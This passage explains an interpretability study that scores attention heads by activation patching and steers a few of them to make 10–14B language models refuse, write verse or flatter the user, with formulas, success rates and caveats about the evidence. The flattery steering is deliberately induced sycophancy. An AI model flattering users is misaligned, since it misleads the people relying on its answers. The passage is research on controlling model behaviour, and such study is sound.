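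They then run the prose prompt again with one attention head's output taken from the verse prompt. The head's score is

score = log P(verse response) − log P(prose response)

with both probabilities computed under the patch. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

log P(r) = Σ log P(rₜ | prompt, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

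The score extends the margin from two tokens to two complete texts. The model only evaluates responses it has already written, so nobody needs to judge new ones at this stage. The formula does not subtract the unpatched score, but this doesn't change the ranking because that score is the same for every head.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered the heads with the highest average scores over 50 prompt pairs. They tested three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters on refusal, verse and flattery of the user. A response counted as a success only if another model gave it top marks for showing the intended behaviour, staying on topic and reading fluently.

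Averaged over many settings, steering heads chosen by activation patching succeeded 40% of the time, and a gradient-based estimate that needs less compute did equally well. The success rate was at most 34% for heads chosen by probes or at random, and 26% for heads ranked by the effect of zeroing them. With the best settings, steering no more than 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time on every task and model except refusal in SOLAR-10.7B.

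Successful steering is weak evidence that the method has found where a choice is made. On the flattery task, steering a random 3% of heads could work every time, and on some tasks steering all the heads worked as well as steering the selected ones. Success also fell to 10–30% on a different set of flattery prompts. The prompts in each refusal pair, such as instructions to plant a bomb or a flower, also differ in topic.

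The total score also does not show when in the response a head matters. Once the model has received "River without end, time flows silent through", the text itself makes more verse likely, with or without the patch, so most of a head's effect could fall on the first few words. Plotting the change in log-probability for each token would show whether the head only starts the verse or also helps sustain it.
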